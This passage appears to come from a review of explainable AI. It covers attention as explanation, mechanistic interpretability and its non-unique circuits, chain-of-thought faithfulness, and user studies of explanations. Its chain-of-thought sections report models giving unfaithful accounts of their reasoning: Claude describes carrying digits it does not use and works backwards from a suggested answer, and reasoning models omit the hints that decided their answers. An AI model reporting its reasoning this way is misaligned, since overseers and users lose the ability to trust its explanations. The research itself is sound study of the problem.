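Later methods try to undo the mixing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one called attention rollout, which is now standard for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer has many layers of attention. Rollout takes each layer's table of weights A, averages it with a table I that represents each position keeping its own information, and multiplies the results:

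(A₁ + I)/2 × (A₂ + I)/2 × …

The product estimates how much information from each original word reaches each position at the end, but it doesn't show what the network does with that information.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the poor correlations but objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had bypassed the trained part of the network that computes attention weights and chosen new weights separately for each review. They hadn't shown that any trained network would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding another one doesn't refute it.

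"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The first checks whether a task needs attention at all by giving every word the same weight. Accuracy barely fell on two news datasets, so the paper excluded them from the debate. The second trains the same network eight times from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. It varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights on that task less surprising.

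In the third test, they trained an adversary, a network rewarded for matching the original's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, it was as accurate as the original, and its attention was substantially different. But its attention couldn't differ as much from the original's as the weights Jain and Wallace had chosen separately for each review.

The fourth test gives fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help the network classify the text. The table shows F1 scores, which are high when a classifier finds most of the positive cases with few false alarms.

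| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences from film reviews | Whole film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights helped more than the adversary's on every task except anaemia, so they aren't arbitrary. They contain information about which words matter for the task, but the result doesn't show that the original network reached its prediction because of those words.

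Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether people want a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They thought their results should make people cautious about looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, and thought a model should then highlight them all.

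Some explanations don't have to be unique. The refused loan applicant has two counterfactuals, and both are true because the lender would approve either altered application, which an auditor can check. Calling attention "an explanation, not the explanation" answers the objection that it isn't unique, but someone still has to show that the explanation is right.

Researchers still use the reply. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats it to defend a system that predicts which laws apply to a legal case. The paper also offers a better defence, a test that removes the sentences with the most attention and checks whether the prediction changes. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) had asked why anyone who wants faithful scores for words would use attention when saliency methods, though flawed, exist for that purpose. *Attention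 Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026) still called the question contested, and noted that most of the evidence came from classifiers rather than models that generate text.

### What counts as a mechanism

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats the attention debate as a lesson in why researchers need to intervene on a network's parts as well as look at them. Mechanistic interpretability, in its strict sense, takes this approach. Olah and colleagues set out its founding claims in *Zoom In* (2020). They argue that networks contain meaningful features, such as a unit that responds to curves; that circuits connect these features in ways people can understand; and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

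According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, Chris Olah coined the term to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which were attracting growing scepticism. They find that people now use "mechanistic" in four ways:

- for research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network
- for any research that looks inside a network
- for the work of a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through concern about catastrophic risks from AI
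- for all research on interpretability, especially of language models

One example of a causal mechanism is the *induction head*, which helps a language model continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B". One part of the network finds an earlier "A", and another attends to what came after it. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads wouldn't qualify, because they don't explain how the network recognises the pattern or how it turns the attended "B" into a prediction.

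Lipton's complaint about "interpretability" applies here too, since research that is mechanistic only in a loose sense can gain credibility from the strict sense. Probing is one example. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's hidden states. A probe may succeed even if the network never uses the property. Yet *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that people now often classify probing as mechanistic, though it is much older than the term.

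In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so it makes sense to ask how well an explanation fits a model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists their four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out false. The auditor's surrogate for the lender's rule makes such predictions but doesn't meet the second condition, because its thresholds belong to her model, and matching outputs don't show that the lender's model contains them.

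Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that other methods of explainable AI divide a system into separate problems and so fail to show how it works as a whole. They think safety requires understanding the whole system, and want researchers to pursue that understanding with strategies from the life sciences.

### How an intervention tests a mechanism

Suppose the lender replaces its rule with a neural network that makes the same decisions, and a researcher claims that one unit represents "income is at least 8". She can run the network on one applicant, replace that unit's activity with its activity from a run on another applicant, and let the network finish. If the network follows the lender's original rule and she is right about the unit, she should get these results:

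| Applicant | Source of the unit's activity | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income 3, two missed payments | Income 9, no missed payments | Approve |
| Income 3, two missed payments | Income 5, no missed payments | Refuse |
| Income 9, two missed payments | Income 3, two missed payments | Refuse |
| Income 9, one missed payment | Income 3, two missed payments | Approve |

The second row shows that the unit doesn't just represent "approve". If it did, copying its value from the applicant with an income of 5, whom the lender would approve, would turn the refusal into an approval. In the fourth row, the applicant still qualifies by the other route, with an income of at least 4 and at most one missed payment. The network's *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which it behaves as expected.

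This is a much harder test than fidelity because the researcher has to be right about an intermediate step, including what happens when it has a value it would not normally have for the applicant.

### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

A mechanism that passes this test may still not be the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. The network was small enough for the researchers to search it exhaustively for circuits.

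They tried the two main strategies for finding a mechanism. In the first, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could compute XOR with everything else removed, and found 85. They then checked which logical operation each unit in a circuit could be performing, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

The second strategy was to start from two candidate algorithms and look for places in the network that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. This search found 159 places with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, including some for each algorithm.

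Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, but didn't solve the problem. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them down to one either.

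Some of this is less damaging than the numbers make it seem. If a network contains two circuits that can each do the job, one may be a backup. Méloux and colleagues count such circuits as incompatible explanations because they place the computation in different parts of the network. The second result is harder to dismiss because two different algorithms passed the strictest causal test available.

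Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are tiny compared with language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

They discuss two kinds of reply. One is to make the test stricter, for example by requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. The other is to stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. Physicists do something similar when they use two formulations of mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions.

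The second reply repeats Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument about attention. A researcher who accepts this reply can no longer claim to have found *the* algorithm that the network runs. That may not matter to an engineer who wants to fix one fault, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what the network will do in unfamiliar conditions, because two mechanisms that have produced the same outputs on every test so far may differ there. Researchers can test every case for a network with two binary inputs, but not for a language model.

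### Whether the aim is realistic

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They write that despite years of effort it "has failed to provide insight into AI behavior" because it rests on a mistaken assumption. In their view, large models are complex systems, and it may be impossible to reduce their behaviour to mechanisms simple enough for people to understand. They would rather study models from the top down, starting from broad patterns in a network's activity.

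Part of their evidence is that Google DeepMind researchers had lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The AI Frontiers article accurately describes this as a decision about one method. The newsletter announcing the article makes the much bigger claim that DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability.

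Other researchers were more hopeful. A month earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Research has also moved towards network internals, though this doesn't show that the methods work. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 31% were about concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, and 19% were about mechanistic interpretability, compared with 18% for feature attributions and saliency maps.

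Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection is strongest against the hope of understanding a large model completely. It is weaker against explanations of particular behaviours, such as Anthropic's work on addition, because researchers can test them one at a time.

### How a language model adds

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes. One estimates the sum at roughly 92, and the other calculates that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these give 95.

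When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, and it would be a good explanation of why the answer is correct, but it didn't match what the researchers had found inside the network. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

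That is very close to the danger Lipton described in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Lipton's example used one model to act and another to explain. Claude does both with a single network, but that doesn't make its explanations faithful. Unlike MYCIN, a language model has no record of its steps to consult when someone asks how it added two numbers.

The finding depends on the tracing method, which replaces parts of the model with a more readable approximation. Lindsey and colleagues say it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Méloux and colleagues' results also suggest that we should be cautious about treating the two routes as the only correct description. Still, the model's answer could be faithful only if the method had missed a carrying procedure altogether.

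### Chains of thought

The model explained its addition after giving the answer, so the explanation couldn't have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model uses each part of the text as input when it writes the next. Moshkovitz and colleagues class it as a post hoc method, but the text can be part of the computation that produces the answer. This is a reason to expect it to be more faithful than an explanation written afterwards, though it can still leave out what most affected the answer.

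In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed that a model's stated reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the correct answer was always (A). This made the models more likely to choose (A), and in one setting biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote reasoning that supported their wrong answers, and only one of the 426 such explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the pattern.

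Later *reasoning models* are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave two of them questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

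Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages shouldn't be read as rates for the systems people use in 2026. The experiment also tests for only one kind of omission. A chain of thought that omits a hint may still describe other steps accurately, but if the hint decided the answer, it leaves out what a reader most needs to know.

Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model. They examined 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that about a quarter treated them as a way to interpret the model. But a model may write down a mistake, correct it internally without writing the correction, and still give the right answer. It may also reach the answer by a shortcut but write out a textbook method. Barez and colleagues don't oppose using chains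 of thought, but they want researchers to check them against the model's behaviour or internals before calling them explanations.

The main reply is that hints like the professor's are too easy, because a model can copy a suggested answer without reasoning in writing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by making the hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing. Their written reasoning then almost always showed that they had used the hints.

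Even necessary working can be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times a cosine it couldn't compute, and told it that a person had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. The researchers traced the 0.8 and found that the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer. Each line of the text followed from the one before, but the 0.8 on which the working depended didn't come from where the text implied.

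If METR is right, a chain of thought is most informative when the problem is too hard to solve without it. Many decisions that people want explained aren't that hard. Suppose a lender asks a language model to assess the applicant with an income of 3 and two missed payments, and her postcode influences the answer. The model could still write a sensible paragraph that mentions only her income and payment record. To find out whether the postcode mattered, the lender would have to change it and run the application again, preferably several times, since a language model's answers can vary for the same input.

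## Whether explanations help people, and whether they are needed

Some philosophers and doctors think we can handle most of the problems that lead people to demand explanations by testing what a system does. A lender, for example, can change the postcode on an application and run it again to see whether the postcode affects the result, without explaining anything. If they are right, it matters less which explanations are faithful. Their case depends partly on whether explanations help the people who receive them, which researchers have tested in dozens of experiments.

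### The case for doing without explanations

The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes the most general version of the case in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She first argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property such as sparsity amounts to interpretability. Lipton had made a similar complaint, but he wanted researchers to say which kind of interpretability they meant. Krishnan would rather they dropped the word where possible and talked about their goals.

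Her second argument is that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. Interpretability is only one possible way to achieve these ends, and we overlook the others if we treat the lack of it as the problem. A lender worried about discrimination could compare how often the model refuses reliable borrowers from different groups, look for gaps in the training data and retrain the model, all without understanding how it works.

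The medical ethicist Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors already use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Medical theories about causes are often incomplete, and plausible ones have led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that when causal knowledge is this unreliable, verifying that something works can be more important than explaining how.

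In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam add that explanations can do harm. They discuss a heat map laid over a chest X-ray that an AI system has classified as pneumonia. The map shows which part of the lung influenced the system, but not whether the system responded to the cloudy patch a doctor would look for or to an irrelevant detail of the image. A doctor will tend to assume it was the cloudy patch, so the map reassures her whether or not the system is working properly. Ghassemi and her colleagues accept that explanations can help developers audit a system as a whole. For decisions about individual patients, they would rely on thorough validation, meaning tests on patients from outside the system's training data.

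Rudin makes the same complaint about saliency maps but concludes that people should replace the black box, while Ghassemi and her co-authors conclude that people should test it more thoroughly.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect that we hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than people. They review evidence that people have poor access to the causes of their own decisions. A loan officer can't describe what happened in his brain when he refused an applicant, and the reasons he gives may not be what moved him. We still accept an answer such as "I thought she couldn't afford it", which refers to beliefs and goals. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should have to provide explanations at that level, and that regulators who demand an account of a system's internal structure may be asking for more than is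 useful.

This is an argument for a lower standard of explanation, so it doesn't support Krishnan's view that we can often do without one. It also has a weakness that has become more obvious since 2019, which is that language models can easily produce explanations in terms of reasons, and these can be false, as the model's account of carrying the 1 was. Humans give false reasons too, but a lender's loan officers won't all make the same mistake, whereas a single model can repeat its mistake in every branch.

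### What validation can miss

The obvious reply to London and Ghassemi is that people only test for problems they have thought of. Doshi-Velez and Kim make the same point with their idea of incompleteness. The best example is the pneumonia model, which rated asthma patients as low risk but would have passed a test on past patients.

London could answer that the hospital should have tested the model in use, as it would test a drug. That would be a much better test, but it might still miss the problem. Suppose a trial gives 2,000 patients the usual care and lets the model decide which of another 2,000 go home. Each group includes 100 patients with asthma, of whom 5 die under the usual care and 15 under the model. If 200 patients die in the first group, and deaths among patients without asthma are the same in both, 210 die in the second. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 10.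 Comparing only the asthma patients would reveal the danger, but someone would have to think of doing so, and 10 people would already have died unnecessarily. The doctors who read the rule about asthma noticed the danger before anyone was harmed.

The comparison with drugs is also weak because a drug's chemistry is the same in every hospital, while a model may depend on local equipment or habits, like the network that relied on the word "portable" in X-rays. A model's success in one hospital is therefore weaker evidence than a drug's that it will work in the next. Validating the model at several hospitals reduces this problem, and so does monitoring it after it goes into use, which regulators already require for drugs.

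A refused loan applicant also can't learn from validation whether the lender has the right number of missed payments on file. Krishnan could reply that the lender only has to show her the record. That would meet this need without an explanation, but EU law entitles her to an explanation as well.

The reply shows that explanations can reveal problems that validation misses, but only if people notice those problems when they see the explanation. In the pneumonia project, specialists who knew how hospitals treat asthma had time to study the model. A doctor or loan officer with a minute for each case may not notice a problem.

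### How much explanations add to accuracy

Experiments on explanations mostly measure satisfaction, prediction of the system's output, reliance and task performance, which are the outcomes Gunning and Aha listed for DARPA. People often mistake a good result on one of these for a good result on another.

The largest recent analysis, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), concerns decisions and combines 33 experiments from 27 articles. Each experiment compared separate groups of people on tasks where every answer was right or wrong. To put results from different tasks on one scale, Haag divided the difference between two groups' average accuracy by the standard deviation, a measure of how much accuracy varies from person to person.

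People given AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. They outperformed people given AI advice without explanations by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), so most of the benefit came from the advice.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The added effect of explanations was 0.28 in the high-risk experiments, 0.11 in the middle group and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, where it was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall figure fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

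No type of explanation did significantly better than the others. The estimates were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The estimate for counterfactuals is weak evidence against Wachter and colleagues, who recommended them for the person affected by a decision, not the person making it. Haag's results also provide little evidence about Rudin's proposal, because most of the experiments used post hoc explanations.

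Individual studies of experts show a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The last gain was not statistically significant, and because the three conditions came in sequence, practice may account for some of the improvement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise found that in visual reasoning, most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction.

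The most encouraging recent trial is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In it, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI support. The others saw the output of GPT-4, a model several generations old by 2026, in one of three formats.

| What radiologists saw | Accuracy of GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
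|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning improved accuracy by helping radiologists recognise the model's mistakes. The last column doesn't support that, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. They also followed a correct diagnosis 94% of the time when the reasoning contained errors and 91% of the time when it didn't, so they don't seem to have checked the reasoning closely.

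Part of the gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on one more case in 20 when asked to reason step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect (accuracy was 94.0% with it and 89.6% with a diagnosis alone). They point out that this restriction also removed some of the cases where AI support made the most difference. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the reasoning were correct still favoured the step-by-step format.

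The result for five possible diagnoses is some evidence against Miller's evaluative AI, but the study did not fully test it. GPT-4 ranked the options and gave only brief support for them, without the evidence against each that Miller wants people to see.

### Right and wrong advice

Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. Such a gap is a common problem in experiments on explanations, because if an AI system is much more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them copy it will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong.

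Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in most of the earlier evidence that explanations help, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 51.1% accurate alone and 74.6% accurate with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone was 87.0% accurate, so leaving people out would have improved accuracy most. Bansal and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, which is usually the reason for keeping both.

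They therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as good as the people. In two of them, online workers judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was 84% accurate. In the third, people answered 20 questions from a law school admission test, and the AI was 65% accurate. The study recruited 1,626 people. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Others also saw explanations, which were highlighted words and phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the test questions.

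On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% when shown the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation. Explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either, even when a person had prepared them. Highlighting evidence for both answers did no better than highlighting evidence for one.

For the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects offset each other in the totals. For example, if an AI were right 84% of the time and explanations raised people's accuracy by 1 point in those cases, a 5.25-point drop in the remaining cases would cancel the gain, because 0.84 × 1 = 0.16 × 5.25. On the book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong, perhaps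 because its mistakes were easier to see.

This undermines the hope, central to DARPA's plan, that explanations would teach people when to rely on a system. If the AI were more accurate, people's greater willingness to accept its advice would do less harm, but there would be less reason to ask a person to check it.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect doctors from a biased model in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 US clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some of the AI predictions came from a model with a deliberate bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps on X-rays, and for the biased predictions they highlighted areas irrelevant to the disease.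 Clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps should have revealed the bias, but they reduced the damage by only about 2 points, which was not statistically significant. This supports Ghassemi and her co-authors' claim that such maps are a poor safeguard for individual patients, but not the stronger claim that the maps make things worse, since most of the harm came from the biased prediction. The result is also a reason for caution about relying on validation alone, because doctors didn't compensate for a faulty model when one reached them.

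### Whether people like explanations

People usually respond well to explanations when researchers ask for their opinion. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added explanations written by a language model to seven kinds of diagram meant to explain an AI system's output. Participants rated their own understanding higher for all seven and their trust significantly higher for six. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers reported significantly more trust in a code-review system when it gave full explanations than when it gave none.

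Neither result shows that the participants understood the system or were right to trust it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an earlier study in which trust rose but final decisions didn't become more accurate. Bansal and colleagues found the same. In one of their beer review groups, the AI highlighted phrases that a person had chosen, including phrases for the opposite answer when its confidence was low. 70% of that group found the AI helpful, compared with 57% of the group that saw only its confidence, but the two groups' accuracy was not significantly different.

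*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites evidence that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content. The radiologists' willingness to accept faulty reasoning fits this evidence. Lipton and Herman feared this would happen if developers tuned explanations to please their users.

Explanations don't always increase trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues that found mixed effects on clinicians. Clear and medically relevant explanations could raise trust, while confusing ones could lower it or make no difference.

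More trust is a benefit only if the system is trustworthy, yet many people treat it as a goal in itself. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 20 of the 34 respondents wanted their explanations to increase trust. Few researchers measure reliance directly. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 23 studies that measured how well people did the task and only two that measured whether they were willing to hand control to the system.

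### Whether readable models do better

Rudin's view that people need a model they can read also gets mixed support from the best-known experiments on the question. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model.

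The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its prediction. These groups all saw the same apartments, and the two versions of the model almost always gave the same prediction after rounding. Differences between the groups could therefore come only from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, people guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following it more closely would have helped them, since the model was more accurate than they were.

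For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's prediction was far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom and didn't account for the odd combination. Surprisingly, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this prediction than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same thing when they repeated the experiment with prices closer to the US average.

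In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards its prediction, using

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. By this measure, people relied about equally on the two-feature model with visible weights and the eight-feature black box. People who saw the model's weights were also no longer worse at correcting its mistake.

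Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, some people saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Among people who saw no warning, those shown the weights again did worse than those who weren't. The warning improved everyone's estimates, and there was no significant difference between the two groups when they saw it.

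These results count against Rudin's hope that a judge who can read a points system will know when to depart from it. But they don't support post hoc explanations, which also give people more information to take in. Some details favour Rudin. The eight-feature model with visible weights did worst in the first two experiments, which fits her preference for models with few features. The researchers also learned that the model would overvalue bathrooms by reading its weights. As with the pneumonia model, people examining the model in advance found the danger, rather than people using it case by case.

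The experiments also confirm Lipton's warning that a model can be interpretable in one sense but not in another. The two-feature model was easier to simulate, but this didn't make people better at using it. Forward simulation, one of the simplified tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested, can therefore be a poor guide to performance on the real task.

Data scientists can misread models even when they have tools to explain them. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists look for problems planted in a dataset, and then surveyed 197 more. They tested SHAP and a generalised additive model, the kind of inherently interpretable model used for pneumonia. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts from either tool showed, and many trusted the tools too much. People can therefore misread a model even when it is designed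 to be readable.

### What DARPA concluded

DARPA's explainable AI programme ended in 2021, after its teams had run user studies with about 12,700 people. The agency's retrospective that year was more positive than most of the experiments above. It reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, and that explanations were especially valuable when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. It also reported that explanations helped only when the task was hard enough, and that those that took too much effort to interpret could make people perform worse.

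The finding about wrong decisions conflicts with what Bansal and colleagues found for beer reviews and test questions. Both could be true, because the teams worked on different tasks with different kinds of explanation, and an explanation may help people correct a mistake only if they can recognise it. But the retrospective summarised results from separate projects without combining them into one estimate, so we can't tell from it how large the benefit was or how often it appeared. One of the teams compared four combinations of explanations and found that none was clearly the best.

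On the evidence so far, explanations most clearly affect what people say about a system. People can also predict a model's output more easily when the model is readable and has few features. The effect on decisions is small, and it may be zero for the post hoc methods used in most of the experiments.

All of these experiments tested people who use a system's advice. An applicant with an income of 3 and two missed payments isn't trying to predict the lender's decisions or improve them. To test whether an explanation helps her, researchers would have to put errors in some applicants' records and compare how many applicants find and correct them with and without an explanation. They could also include a group who see only their records. Krishnan might expect that group to do as well as the one given explanations.
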